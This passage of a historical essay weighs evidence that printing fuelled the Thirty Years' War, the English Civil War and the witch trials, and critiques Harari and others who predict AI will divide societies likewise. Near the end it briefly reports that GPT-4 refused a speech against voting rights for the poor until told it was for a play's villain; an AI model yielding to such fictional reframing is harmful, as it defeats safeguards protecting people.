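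Wilson also points out that no government or church called on ordinary people to fight a holy war. The Bohemian rebels asked the Ottoman sultan for troops rather than arm their own peasants, who would have wanted concessions. Clergy and exiles often saw the war as a fight for their church, but Wilson thinks most other people involved saw their religious goals as distant and pursued them pragmatically.

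Axel Gotthard, a German historian, holds that within the Empire this was a confessional war. He called it one in the title of a 2002 article, *Der deutsche Konfessionskrieg seit 1619*, and attributed it in the subtitle to a breakdown in political communication. Wilson summarises his fuller argument in a review of Gotthard's 2016 textbook. Gotthard thinks the Peace of Augsburg was ahead of its time because it attempted a political settlement while people still believed that there was only one religious truth and that tolerating error put souls at risk. Catholics and Protestants argued in legal language because everyone in the Empire did, but they used it to defend exclusive claims to the truth. By 1608 the Empire had split into two camps that could no longer negotiate. Protestant princes formed a Union that year, and Maximilian founded a Catholic League the next.

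This is a serious explanation of why the parties found compromise so hard, but the Union is weak evidence for it. According to Wilson's review article *The Thirty Years War 1618-48*, most of the Empire's Lutheran rulers and cities never joined. The members had to ask their Lutheran and Calvinist clergy not to stir up hatred of each other, and the Union collapsed in 1621 without formally fighting the League. Wilson adds that Gotthard himself repeatedly concedes that most leading figures were unprepared for a major war and unwilling to enter one.

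### What the alliances show

Alliances in the Thirty Years' War often crossed confessional lines, which counts against the view that the war was about religion. Catholic France paid Lutheran Sweden to fight the Catholic emperor and later joined the war on Sweden's side. Most Lutheran princes in the Empire tried to stay neutral or backed the emperor. Peter Melander, a Calvinist, commanded the imperial army in 1647 and 1648, although the emperor had officially banned his religion.

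Wilson regards cooperation across confessional lines as part of the war's structure, while Gotthard treats instances of it as borderline cases in a conflict that mostly followed those lines. The French alliance is weak evidence against Gotthard, because his claim is about the Empire and France was an outside power with its own quarrel with Spain. Saxony is a harder case for him. Its Lutheran elector helped Ferdinand against the Bohemians, joined Sweden in 1631 and made peace with the emperor in 1635. His religion stayed the same, so it cannot explain why he changed sides.

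The alliances are better evidence about how the war continued than about how it began, because rulers can start fighting over religion and later choose allies for other reasons. Wilson accepts that Ferdinand's policy of favouring Catholics directly provoked the revolt in Bohemia. Wilson and Gotthard therefore disagree partly about whether to call a dispute religious when it concerned both worship and access to office.

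Other German historians take positions in between. Herfried Münkler, writing in *APuZ* (2018), a journal of Germany's civic education agency, says that the war combined confessional questions with strategic ones and struggles for power. Elsewhere he calls religion an "accelerator" of political conflicts. Johannes Burkhardt sees the conflict as a war over the formation of states. He mocks the usual image of Prague as the spark in a powder barrel, and suggests that historians check whether the situation was really so explosive. Georg Schmidt thinks attempts to manage the crisis failed because each party believed that God was on its side and expected the other to give way.

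On balance, Wilson has the stronger case about the war as a whole. The Bohemian revolt probably would not have taken the form it did without religious division, but that division does not explain why a revolt that Ferdinand had crushed by the end of 1620 grew into a war that lasted until 1648.

### A century between the pamphlets and the war

The dates make it hard to blame print for the Thirty Years' War. The war began 101 years after the ninety-five theses and 94 years after German pamphlet production peaked. For the last 63 of those years, from 1555 to 1618, the Empire had no general war, although there was local fighting, such as a struggle over Cologne in the 1580s. Wilson notes that modern Germany did not have a longer peace until the one that began in 1945. Schmidt, in *Der Dreißigjährige Krieg*, warns against treating these decades only as a prelude to the war. He argues that the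 Empire had neutralised its religious dispute politically, while western Europe had religious and civil wars.

France also had presses and a divided population, but it was in civil war for much of this time. The Peace of Augsburg probably explains the difference better than print does, since it gave Lutheran princes a legal position that the Huguenots lacked.

Print could still have contributed to the war indirectly. The pamphlets of the 1520s helped to create Protestant territories, and without those territories there would have been no Union and no dispute over who could hold the church lands. But this is a remote cause, and showing a more direct one would require evidence that printed polemic in the years before 1618 made rulers or subjects more willing to fight.

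Printed prophecies and images of the comet of November 1618 helped people make sense of a war that was already under way, so they do not provide such evidence. Many people connected the comet with the war, and Andreas Bähr has written a study of their interpretations, but Wilson objects that it appeared six months after the revolt had started. Comets had also appeared in 1577, 1580, 1582, 1596 and 1607 without frightening Europe's leaders into major wars. Matthias Merian's famous engraving of the 1618 comet came out only in 1635.

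### Newspapers and propaganda during the war

Weekly newspapers were newer than Luther's pamphlets, but they seem an unlikely cause of the Thirty Years' War. Johann Carolus of Strasbourg had been selling handwritten newsletters to subscribers, and in 1605 he began printing them to save the labour of copying. Wolfenbüttel, Frankfurt and Berlin also had papers before the war. These early papers were mostly dry, with short reports from correspondents in other cities and little comment or explanation. A publisher needed his local government's permission, so he had good reason to avoid inflammatory opinions.

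Pamphlets and broadsheets were more partisan, and both sides used them from the start. The Bohemian rebels published a defence of their actions within days of throwing the officials out of the window. After White Mountain, Catholic artists mocked Frederick as the "Winter King" because he had reigned for little more than one winter. The victors captured the papers of Christian of Anhalt, Frederick's chief adviser, and Maximilian had a selection printed to show that the Protestant leaders had been plotting. Frederick's supporters replied by publishing captured Catholic letters.

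When Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden invaded in 1630, he issued a manifesto in several languages. Like Condé in France, he focused on political grievances, in this case against the emperor, and played down religion. Protestant broadsheets, however, showed him as a lion from the north, sent by God to rescue the true Church. This fits Wilson's observation that the idea of a struggle between Protestants and Catholics was largely confined to polemics and to commentators far from the fighting.

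The most widely reported event of the war was the sack of Magdeburg, a Lutheran city allied with Sweden. On 20 May 1631 the imperial and League army under Count Tilly stormed the city, which then burned down. Around 20,000 people died. Printers published more than two hundred pamphlets and dozens of illustrated broadsheets about the disaster. Many punned on the city's name, which suggests the German word for maiden, and presented the attack as an old man's violent courtship. Each side blamed the other for the fire.

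These reports spread horror across Protestant Europe, and Protestant soldiers later invoked Magdeburg when they killed Catholics who tried to surrender. Print may therefore have made the war more brutal. Its effect on alliances is harder to show. Brandenburg joined Sweden that June, but only after Gustavus Adolphus had brought his army to Berlin. Saxony joined in September, after Tilly had invaded it. Both rulers had read about Magdeburg, but armies on their own territory gave them a more pressing reason to side with Sweden.

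Print had a clearer influence on how later generations understood the war. Wilson traces the classic religious interpretation to mainly Protestant authors writing in the fifty years after the Peace of Westphalia. Nineteenth-century Protestant historians then established it in scholarship and schools.

### The surge of 1641

Charles I ruled three kingdoms and faced a revolt in each. The Scots rose in 1639–40 after he tried to impose a new prayer book on their church. The Irish rose in October 1641, and war began in England in August 1642. The argument that print came first is therefore about England, although the Scots had also sent printed appeals to English readers.

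Charles had to call the English Parliament to pay for an army against the Scots, after ruling without it for eleven years. In the summer of 1641 Parliament abolished Star Chamber and High Commission, two royal courts that had punished people for unlicensed printing. The system of checking books before publication then broke down. The monopoly of the Stationers' Company, the London guild that had policed the trade, broke down too, according to *Fair Observer*.

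The table combines counts from a history excerpted on the blog Far Outliers (2023), Clegg's *The end of censorship* (2009), and Hill's *The printing explosion 1640-1660*. George Thomason was a London bookseller who tried to buy a copy of everything published.

| Year | Surviving titles | Titles Thomason collected | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1630s (yearly average) | just over 600 | – | Charles rules without Parliament |
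| 1640 | 848 | 22 | Parliament meets |
| 1641 | 2,042 or 2,177 | 721 | Courts abolished; Irish rising |
| 1642 | 4,188 | more than 2,000 (2,134 in Clegg) | War begins in England in August |

Thomason's purchases exaggerate the surge in titles. He had hardly begun collecting in 1640, so his purchases grew almost a hundredfold by 1642, while the number of surviving titles grew about fivefold. His collection also created a survival bias, since he saved pamphlets that might otherwise have disappeared. But this bias cannot account for the whole surge, because even without the items he bought, about 1,450 titles remain for 1641 and 2,050 for 1642, far more than for 1640.

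Also, an eight-page pamphlet and an eight-hundred-page book each count as one title, so printers could have produced many more titles without using much more paper. For readers who wanted news, though, the number of cheap new titles probably mattered more than the amount of paper.

Historians disagree about the reason for the surge. Most, including Fredrick Siebert, have thought that printers took advantage of the end of licensing. Clegg reports that the bibliographers D. F. McKenzie and Sheila Lambert challenged this emphasis, and that historians still dispute how strict censorship had been beforehand. Rising demand is an alternative explanation, because a sitting Parliament, the trial of the king's chief minister and a revolt in Ireland gave Londoners far more to read about than they had had in the 1630s. Braddick (2024), in *John Hammond and the Explosion of Print in 1641*, studies a single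 printer and stresses commercial as well as political opportunities. The crisis was probably both a cause and an effect of the printing, but many of the titles of 1642 appeared after the war had begun, so they cannot have helped to start it.

The freedom did not last. *De facto freedom, de facto authority* (Mendle, 1995) describes how Parliament gradually took over the crown's old partnership with the Stationers for its own purposes. Parliament brought back licensing in June 1643, and enforcement could be severe. *Print, Censorship, and Ideological Escalation in the English Civil War* (Como, 2012) links a raid in February 1644 to the ruin of Gregory Dexter, a printer of radical books.

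### News of massacre in Ireland

The Irish rising gave English printers their most alarming subject. Catholic rebels in Ulster attacked Protestant settlers, and the revolt soon spread to other parts of Ireland. By most modern estimates, the rebels killed several thousand people, and they drove many more from their homes, often in winter. Later English writers claimed at least 150,000 dead, which probably exceeded the entire settler population. The allegation that the revolt began with a general massacre is still "sharply contested", according to the publisher's description of Ó Siochrú and Ohlmeyer's *Ireland: 1641*.

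London pamphlets had titles such as *Bloudy Newes from Ireland* and *Worse and Worse Newes from Ireland*. Shagan (1997) notes in *Constructing Discord* that most were a single folded sheet, which made them very cheap. Pamphleteers borrowed images from John Foxe's sixteenth-century book of Protestant martyrs and from atrocity stories about the war in Germany. Other pamphlets claimed that Catholic plots had been discovered in England, including one in Derbyshire and another to massacre the people of London. Not all readers believed such stories. A 1642 pamphlet titled *No Pamphlet, But a Detestation* condemned false reports about the rebellion.

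The news mattered politically because England needed an army to put down the revolt, and Parliament's leaders feared that Charles would use it against them if he commanded it. The rebels added to this fear by falsely claiming that he had authorised their rising. In March 1642 Parliament ordered the country to obey commanders it had chosen, Charles forbade this, and by August the two sides were at war.

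*Colonialist intervention in a metropolitan revolution* (Kelsey, 2024) shows how one of the best-known accounts of the rising entered this dispute. Officials in Dublin commissioned eight Protestant clergymen to collect sworn statements from refugees. By 8 March 1642 the clergymen had 641 statements, and they included extracts from 78 of them in a work known as the *Remonstrance*. Their leader, Henry Jones, presented it to the House of Commons on 16 March, during the quarrel over the army, and the Commons immediately ordered it printed.

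Kelsey concludes that the Dublin officials behind the *Remonstrance* wanted to isolate Charles and help his opponents in the Commons. Historians had usually thought it mainly sought charity for the refugees and support for reconquering Ireland. Kelsey compared the dates of the extracts with their order in the text and found that 26 statements from the first full week of work formed the core of what looks like an early draft. This draft dealt mostly with what rebels had reportedly said, including their claims about the king. The passages on the settlers' sufferings probably came later. His evidence about the drafting is good, but he is inferring the officials' motives. Some contemporaries inferred the same motives. In 1643 the royalist Marquess of Ormond had several of the sponsors arrested, partly for publishing evidence that blamed the king.

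This is stronger evidence for an effect of print than anything from the Thirty Years' War. The reports came before the fighting in England, reached a wide public and were directly relevant to the dispute that started the war. But other sources also caused alarm. Parliament first learned of the rising from official letters, and refugees told their own stories. In January 1642 Charles also entered the Commons with armed men to arrest five members, which gave his opponents a reason to distrust him that had nothing to do with pamphlets about Ireland.

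Historians also disagree about how divided England was before 1641. Conrad Russell and Kevin Sharpe thought it was fairly stable until a series of sudden events, many of them in Scotland and Ireland, broke the existing consensus. On this view, the Irish rising and the panic that followed explain much of the breakdown. Shagan disagrees. He found that the pamphlets on Ireland reflected two ways of thinking about Catholicism, and that similar differences had appeared in the 1620s, when Charles was negotiating to marry a Spanish princess. If Shagan is right, the pamphlets of 1641 inflamed an older division. Either way, print probably made war in England more likely, and perhaps earlier, but the revolts in Scotland and Ireland began before the surge in printing could have had much effect on them.

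### Attempts to measure the links

Economists have studied religion and war in this period with methods like those they used to study the conversion of cities. In *Foreshadowing Mars*, Barber, Jetter and Krieger (2023) asked whether European states were more likely to start wars when their people were more religious. They measured religiosity between 1500 and 1714 by the share of religious words in books and the share of babies with distinctly Christian names, then compared both measures with a list of wars between states.

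The plain correlations between religious language and attacks were positive but weak. War could also make people more religious, so Barber and colleagues used solar eclipses as an instrumental variable. Few people could explain an eclipse scientifically, and many took it as a sign from God. A state was more likely to attack another in the year after an eclipse was visible from its capital. Eclipses below the horizon had no such effect. From the eclipses, they estimated that a typical rise in religious language led to one extra attack on a given state every 12.5 years. On average, a state attacked a given rival about once a century.

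That estimate is about fifty times the plain one, an even more suspicious gap than in Rubin's work on presses. An eclipse might also have encouraged war in other ways, for instance if astrologers told a king that it foretold his enemy's defeat. In any case, the results provide little evidence about Catholics and Protestants. The effect was about three times as large for attacks on Islamic states, and Barber and colleagues' religious data covered neither Sweden nor the emperor as an attacker. They used books only to measure religious feeling and did not test whether printing changed it.

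Bosshart and Weigand (2025), in *Crisis, State Capacity, and the Rise of Autocracy*, studied the consequences of the Thirty Years' War for 2,230 towns in Central Europe. Armies passed through or occupied 863 of them. In these towns, the regional parliament was 67% more likely to disappear, and rulers collected more taxes directly. To check that armies had not chosen unusual towns, Bosshart and Weigand used military letters to reconstruct routes that commanders had considered but not taken, and the results held up.

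Bosshart and Weigand explain the change by the need to supply troops. Towns preferred regular taxes to plunder, and rulers were in the best position to organise them. Rulers kept these powers after the armies left. The same towns later produced more portraits of rulers and more prints with military titles, which Bosshart and Weigand interpret as propaganda for the new regimes. Such prints were rare, and the surviving ones may not be a fair sample, but the increase began only after the troops arrived, so here the war influenced what was printed.

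Neither study measures any effect of printing on war, and economists do not seem to have estimated one. An estimate would be difficult because every major power had printers working for it by 1618, so there is no obvious group of states without print to compare them with.

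## Printing and the witch trials

Sociologists have tried to measure the effect of print on the witch trials, another kind of violence from the period of the religious wars. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. The trials are now a common example in debates about AI, mainly because the historian Yuval Noah Harari used them in *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks.

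### Harari's argument

Harari argues that people do not get closer to the truth just by having more information. In Audible's interview *With “Nexus,” Yuval Noah Harari gives AI the big-history treatment*, he calls the opposite view naive and says it is common in Silicon Valley. He expects the truth to lose in an open competition because finding it takes time and money, while anyone can make up a story for nothing, and because the truth is often complicated or painful. In a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, he adds that societies therefore need scientists, journalists and judges to pick out what is true.

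Harari argues that the printing press helped to spread witch-hunting. His main example is the *Malleus maleficarum*, or *The Hammer of Witches*, a manual for finding and prosecuting witches. As Wink (2025) summarises his comparison in *Information has no essential link to truth*, the *Malleus* was an international bestseller and far outsold *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres* (1543), in which Nicolaus Copernicus argued that the earth goes round the sun. According to SuperSummary's guide to *Nexus*, Harari attributes this to printers earning more from lurid tales of witchcraft than from science. In Wink's notes, the press accelerated both witch-hunting and science. Harari does not say that it caused the trials by itself.

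The general point holds even if printing did not help to cause the witch trials. In the late 1620s, after more than 170 years of printing, the authorities in Würzburg and Bamberg were still executing people for an imaginary crime, and more books had not prevented this.

### The Hammer of Witches

The *Malleus* began with a failed prosecution, which Broedel (2003) describes in *The Malleus Maleficarum and the construction of witchcraft*. In 1485 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican inquisitor, accused fourteen people in Innsbruck of witchcraft. One of them, Helena Scheuberin, had spat at him in the street and told her neighbours to avoid his sermons. When Kramer questioned her about her sexual history, the bishop's representatives objected that it was irrelevant. They allowed a defence lawyer to take part, who pointed out errors in Kramer's procedure, and the commission dismissed the case and released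 the suspects.

Everyone in the room believed in witchcraft, but they disagreed about what a witch was and how a court could recognise one. Kramer went to Cologne and wrote the *Malleus* to answer his critics. A printer in Speyer published it in 1487, though popular accounts often give 1486. Kramer named a Cologne theologian, Jacob Sprenger, as co-author, but Sprenger probably wrote none of it. Broedel thinks the book does not represent what educated people thought at the time.

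Kramer's book combined a theory of witchcraft with practical instructions. He described witches as members of a conspiracy with the devil, as well as villagers who harmed their neighbours by magic. He urged secular judges to prosecute them, and approved of torture and hearsay evidence that courts normally restricted. To give the book authority, he included a papal bull against witchcraft and an endorsement from Cologne's theologians.

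Earlier authors had been developing the theory since about 1430, before Gutenberg's press, but it had mostly stayed among theologians and inquisitors.

### A test on 553 cities

Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao, in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (2024), tested whether printing the *Malleus* helped to spread the trials. They collected data on 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire from 1400 to 1679, about a quarter of which held at least one witch trial. They asked what made a city more likely to hold its first trial in a given year, and dropped each city from the sample after its first trial because they wanted to explain how the practice reached new places. They reused the map of trade routes from the study of Luther's network, which Pfaff and Hsiao had also worked on.

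The researchers measured exposure to the *Malleus* in two ways. One was simply the number of editions printed anywhere in the previous ten years. The other gave more weight to editions from nearby:

exposure to the *Malleus* = sum of (editions printed in each city in the past ten years ÷ √distance to that city)

An edition from 100 km away therefore counted twice as much as one from 400 km away. They measured exposure to other cities' trials in the same two ways, counting people tried instead of editions.

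They controlled for battles between Catholics and Protestants, unusual temperatures and rainfall, trade links and the type of city government. They also allowed for the Rhineland's fuller records. The main analysis ends in 1650, the last year covered by their catalogue of printed books.

| Factor | Odds of a first witch trial |
|---|---|
| More editions of the *Malleus* in the past ten years | 30% higher |
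| Nearness to the place of printing | No clear relationship |
| More people tried nearby in the past ten years | Higher |
| More direct trade links | 27% higher |
| Trade links to well-connected cities | About 12 times as high |
| Free or imperial city | Five to six times as high |
| Member of the Hanseatic League | 82% lower |
| Unusual temperature or rainfall | No clear relationship |

For the editions and the trade links, the table shows the effect of a typical difference (one standard deviation). For the *Malleus*, that is an increase from about one edition in the past decade to about three. On average, only about five cities in the sample held their first trial in any decade, so a 30% rise means one or two more.

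Doten-Snitker and colleagues call this association modest, but they think it would be larger if they knew how many copies printers made and where the copies went. They conclude that printing helped spread the new theory of witchcraft but did not create it, and that cities then learned from neighbours that had begun holding trials.

### What the test cannot separate

The lack of any effect of distance is a bigger problem than the size of the estimate. Doten-Snitker and colleagues reasonably reply that books travel easily. But the simple count of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so the 30% figure comes from comparing one period with another. Anything else that made trials more common across the Empire in the same years could have produced that figure.

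Printers might also have reissued the *Malleus* because trials had made people want it. Doten-Snitker and colleagues point out that only five of the nine cities that printed it held trials, and that three of those five held none after 1489. This is good evidence against local demand, but a printer could sell a Latin book far beyond his own city. Dittmar and Seabold used printers' deaths as a source of chance variation to separate supply from demand, but the witch-trial study has no such source.

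The strong effect of trade links is also ambiguous, because merchants carried books as well as news of trials, so part of the effect could be due to print. People also spread witch-hunting in person. A chaplain who had worked with Kramer on a case in Ravensburg in 1484 moved to a better post in nearby Isny, where he promoted a hunt that led to dozens of executions. He had learned the theory directly from Kramer, before the *Malleus* existed.

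### A fifty-year gap and a late peak

The dates also fit poorly with a simple story in which the trials followed the book's publication. The table compares the dates of the editions with those of the large hunts that Doten-Snitker and colleagues name.

| Years | Editions of the *Malleus* | Large hunts |
|---|---|---|
| 1487–1520 | 14 | – |
| 1521–1573 | None | Wiesensteig (1562–63) |
| 1574–1620 | 15 | Trier (1581–93), Osnabrück (1583), Fulda (1603–06) |
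| 1621–1650 | None | Würzburg (1625–31), Bamberg (1627–32) |

(These editions add up to 29, although the researchers' data contain 28.)

None of the large hunts on this list began during the 33 years in which the fourteen editions appeared. The Wiesensteig hunt began more than forty years after the last edition, and the hunts in Würzburg and Bamberg came about 140 years after Kramer first published. By comparison, the first cities converted within a few years of the main burst of evangelical pamphlets.

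Some of the delay may be because people kept using old copies. By the 1520s the *Malleus* was the standard work on witchcraft in Central European libraries, and a magistrate in 1562 could have consulted a copy from 1500. Cochlaeus had worried about heretical books because they too could be read long after they were printed. Doten-Snitker and colleagues also counted editions over five-year and twenty-year periods, and found no immediate relationship between new editions and trials. They think people needed time to read the book, discuss it and see what other cities did.

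This is plausible, but if old copies mattered so much, the number of new editions in the previous ten years is a poor measure of who had access to the book. Other causes could also have intervened during the long delay. Between 1520 and 1620 the Empire divided into rival confessions, and in 1532 Charles V issued a criminal code that made harmful magic a capital offence. Doten-Snitker and colleagues believe the *Malleus* influenced such laws. If so, their estimate may understate the effect of print, because it can't capture print's very indirect influence through legislation.

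### Why the courts mattered

Witch trials required a willing court, and Innsbruck shows what could happen when judges insisted on ordinary procedure. In Nuremberg, by contrast, the council consulted Kramer's book in 1489 while considering charges against local people, and authorities in Trier cited it to justify trials in the early 1580s. Later, some rulers hired specialists who had studied the manuals and travelled from place to place running prosecutions. These courts tortured suspects until they named accomplices, so one accusation could lead to dozens of arrests.

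The odds of a trial also varied much more with a city's government than with the printing of the *Malleus*. Free and imperial cities were far more likely than other cities to hold a first trial. This surprised Doten-Snitker and colleagues, who had expected lawyers in such cities to resist Kramer's methods. Hanseatic cities were far less likely to hold one, but their merchant governments may not be the whole reason, because most of these cities were in the north and east, further from the religious fighting and the places that printed the *Malleus*. Still, a printed manual was dangerous mainly where a court accepted its rules of evidence.

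### Did the *Malleus* outsell Copernicus?

Harari is almost certainly right that the *Malleus* outsold Copernicus's *On the Revolutions*. University of Cambridge's *Copernicus's Book* estimates that the first two editions of *On the Revolutions*, in 1543 and 1566, had 400 to 500 copies each. Nicolaus Copernicus University's *History of the Editions* adds a third, from Amsterdam in 1617. Nobody knows the print runs of the *Malleus*, but even at only 500 copies each, its 28 editions would total 14,000 copies, compared with about 1,000 for Copernicus's first two. The *Malleus* was first published more than fifty years earlier, but even between 1543 and 1620 it had 15 editions to Copernicus's three.

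Surviving copies give a very different impression. More than 800 copies of the *Malleus* still exist. Times Higher Education's *On a paper trail of Copernican revolutionaries* (2004) reports that at least 601 copies of Copernicus's first two editions survive, well over half of those printed. This is an extreme case of survival bias, because owners took much better care of Copernicus's book.

The comparison is less useful as evidence about truth and falsehood. Kramer wrote for judges and clergy, who could apply his instructions without special training, while Copernicus wrote a mathematical work that only a few hundred people in Europe could follow. Remnant Trust's *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres by Nicolai Copernicus* says that the first printing failed to sell out, but the Nicolaus Copernicus University's history describes the book as popular from the start among specialists,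 many of whom filled its margins with notes. One owner was Johannes Kepler, who later worked out that the planets move in ellipses. A technical book can change a science through a few readers like him, so low sales do not show that true ideas were losing out to false ones.

The buyers who wanted science and those who wanted superstition also overlapped. Many of Copernicus's contemporaries hoped his tables would improve their astrological predictions. It would be fairer to compare the *Malleus* with printed books that attacked the trials, since both addressed the same question and many of the same readers.

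### The printed case against the trials

Some books questioned claims about witchcraft. In 1563 the Dutch physician Johann Weyer argued that women accused of witchcraft were mentally ill and needed treatment. The French essayist Michel de Montaigne, who had visited imprisoned suspects, reached a similar conclusion in 1580. In 1677 the English physician John Webster complained that writers on witchcraft mostly copied one another and offered no evidence of their own. Julie Walsh, a philosopher at Wellesley College, describes these critics in The Conversation's *From printing presses to Facebook feeds*.

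The sceptics' books support Harari's general point, because Weyer and Montaigne published good arguments before most of the worst German hunts but did not prevent them. The books also make it harder to argue that print helped only the witch-hunters, since sceptics reached readers through it too. Walsh thinks doubts about evidence helped to end the trials in the eighteenth century.

Walsh nevertheless defends the comparison with misinformation online. She argues that the hunts could not have reached so far without printed manuals, and that repetition made false claims seem credible, as it does on social media. Montaigne had noticed something similar, writing that the witches near him were "in mortal danger every time some new author comes along". He was well placed to observe this, but he was describing his impression of one region. Walsh's claim that the manuals were necessary goes further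 than the statistical evidence, which shows only a modest association.

### What survives of Harari's argument

Reviewers have mostly judged the example as part of Harari's larger case about AI. Bellamy (2024), in *Yuval Noah Harari’s Nexus*, accepts that the *Malleus* played a pivotal role in spreading the hunts. A review in The Listener was critical but found many of the historical stories thought-provoking. It described the hunts as misinformation campaigns driven by a "brand-new technology", which is misleading because the press was more than a century old when the largest German hunts began. In a review summarised by The Week, the historian Daniel Immerwahr credited Harari with a "taste for provocative simplifications". Ferguson (2025), in *The Doom Nexus*, was harsher, saying that Harari's alarm about AI rested on "shallow scholarship".

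Harari's best-supported point about the witch trials is the general one that printing made both false and true claims cheaper to spread, and readers did not reliably choose the true ones. Bill Gates, who had thought that more information was always good, concedes in a comment printed in *Nexus* that Harari was right about this. The claim that print helped spread a theory of witchcraft beyond a small group of clergy is also reasonable. The evidence does not support the stronger claims that the press set off the hunts or that Europe would have avoided them without it.

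However, the trials are a poor example of truth losing in an open competition, because Kramer's ideas had the backing of a pope, theologians and eventually many courts, the authorities that were supposed to sort truth from error. Harari partly recognises this when he describes witch-hunting as a bureaucracy of officials and theologians as well as printers. His remedy of stronger institutions should therefore specify that they be open to challenge. The suspects at Innsbruck went free because the court let a lawyer challenge the inquisitor, while courts that accepted Kramer's methods made it very hard for anyone to prove him wrong.

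## Arguments that AI will divide societies as printing did

Harari's account of the witch trials still circulates in essays such as *AI futures* (2026), and he is one of several writers who use the history of printing to predict what AI will do to politics. Most of them expect division. Their arguments have to meet three conditions:

- What they say about printing is true.
- The same mechanism exists in AI.
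- That mechanism is enough to produce the result they predict, without help from other causes that may be missing today.

The first condition gets the least attention. The book historian Drimmer (2025) writes in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* that many people doubt AI will "democratize knowledge" as the press supposedly did, but that she has yet to see any of them question the claim about the press. She points out that printed paper has no effect without roads to carry it and people who can already read, and that selling more copies of something does not give anyone a say in government. Drimmer is criticizing optimists who want to sell AI, but pessimists also often accept their history without checking it.

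### A century of war

Ferguson accuses Harari of alarmism about AI, but in 2017 he drew a gloomy comparison between printing and the internet in *The False Prophecy of Hyperconnection*, a Foreign Affairs article. His argument is the most developed version of the claim that printing led to war, and it is easy to extend to AI. Luther hoped for a "priesthood of all believers", which Ferguson compares to Mark Zuckerberg's "global community" on Facebook, but Europe got "more than a century of bloody religious conflict". Ferguson blames homophily, the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves. He argues that places with literacy and population density like urban Germany's took up the new religion, while more rural places reacted against it.

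Ferguson's dates are right, but Protestantism did not consistently spread where presses did. Italy's cities had plenty of presses and stayed Catholic, while Norway and Finland became Lutheran before they had any. Within the Holy Roman Empire, whether a territory became Protestant or stayed Catholic depended mostly on its prince or council. Ferguson also writes that Catholic rulers could not destroy Protestant networks even with mass executions. That was true in France, but the Habsburgs suppressed the Hussite church in Bohemia, and the Inquisition and the Venetian state kept Protestant books away from almost all Italians.

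The novelist Alderman (2025) makes the claim more strongly in *Don't Burn Anyone at the Stake Today*. She writes that the press "led to hundreds of years of torture and bloodshed" over small differences of doctrine. She calls the present the third "information crisis", after the inventions of writing and printing, and expects it to get worse before it gets better. In her view, too much information makes people anxious and angry because they find out how much they don't know, and that people they like hold opinions they find stupid or prejudiced. She imagines that people felt much the same after the invention of printing, when they learned that the man next door had different ideas about the communion bread.

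Alderman admits that this is speculative. Some of the evidence from France supports her, since the rioters Davis studied regarded their neighbours' heresy as a pollution. But they knew who the heretics were from living beside them, and the militiamen who did much of the killing in 1572 had been arresting the same people for years. The Empire's people were just as divided and had just as many pamphlets, yet the Empire went 63 years without a general war. The Church burned Hus decades before Gutenberg's Bible, and Alderman acknowledges that burning heretics did not depend on print.

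Alderman's mechanism also fits social media better than it fits AI. Facebook shows people what their relatives think, whereas a chatbot answers one person in private. Generative AI has only a small part in her opening argument, as one more way to do research faster.

The argument from war therefore fails on the first condition, and would fail on the third even if the history were sound. Printed polemic probably hardened hostility in France and made war in England more likely, but the wars also needed disputed successions, rulers who could not settle their quarrels, and armies. Two scholars commenting on Dittmar and Seabold's research in Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* made a more careful claim. Margaret O'Mara, a historian at the University of Washington, called technology "an accelerant" and said that new media cause political turbulence when people have already lost faith in their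 institutions. Paul Starr of Princeton warned against technological determinism, because censorship, guilds and literacy all affected what printing did. Their claim fits the sixteenth-century evidence, but it makes the prediction about AI depend mostly on the state of a country's institutions.

### Do extreme voices come first?

In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Content moderation and its dis-content-moderators* (2022), Palmer calls her theory of who gains first from a new medium the "Early Adopter effect". People whom the old media shut out have a strong reason to spend the money and effort needed to learn a new one, while those already well served have little. The authorities have also not yet learned to police it. So the first voices to grow louder are the ones that most frighten the community, both good and bad.

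One of Palmer's examples is the mimeograph, a cheap duplicating machine of the twentieth century. Typesetting was economical only for a thousand copies or more, but anyone with a mimeograph could make a hundred at home. Gay and lesbian groups, civil rights organisers, minority-language newspapers and the Ku Klux Klan all used it. She thinks the pamphlet did the same for Luther, because governments had become good at controlling who could preach but not what pamphlets circulated.

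Palmer's claim that this happens in every information revolution is too strong, because the Church was one of the first big customers of the press. She can reply that the pamphlet trade was a separate, later revolution, and the figures support her here, since evangelicals switched to German pamphlets well before their Catholic opponents did. But Luther was a professor with a prince to protect him, and he far outsold his more radical colleague Karlstadt. In France, Catholics had the early advantage. The German pamphlet boom favoured popular writers whom some of the authorities wanted to silence, but the most extreme writers did not sell best.

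The comparison with AI is even weaker. Using a chatbot takes almost no effort, and more than a million people signed up for ChatGPT within days of its launch, so its first users were not all outcasts. A chatbot also reduces the work of writing without providing an audience, so the user still has to publish the result somewhere. A small extremist group with no good writers might gain more from this than a political party with a paid staff, but that is a narrower advantage than the one Palmer describes.

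The companies that run chatbots can also refuse to help, though not reliably. In 2023 Palmer asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for a speech in favour of taking the vote away from the poor, and it wrote one. GPT-4 refused until she said the speech was for the villain of a play. People who don't want a company monitoring them can run a smaller model themselves. Fringe groups will probably use AI, but Palmer's theory gives little reason to think they will gain the most from it.

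Palmer herself was hopeful about AI in that 2023 essay. She wrote that giving more people the means of expression "always aids the democratization of power", though she added that policy will decide how well or badly the change goes. The peasants' revolt of 1525 is a counterexample. Rebels across the Empire took up a printed programme, but their defeat left the princes stronger.

### The loss of a shared reality

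Another common worry is that AI will leave people without shared facts, as printing supposedly did when it broke up Christendom. Harari says in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* (2024) that something like this has already happened. He counts the algorithms that choose what people see on social media as primitive AIs, and says they "have fragmented our societies".

Western Christendom broke into a few large churches, each with a ruler to enforce its teaching, rather than into private realities. Cantoni found that by 1600 few cities differed in religion from the territory around them. A Lutheran in Saxony shared his beliefs with nearly everyone he met. If Gotthard is right, Catholics and Protestants even agreed that there was only one religious truth, which is partly why they found it hard to compromise.

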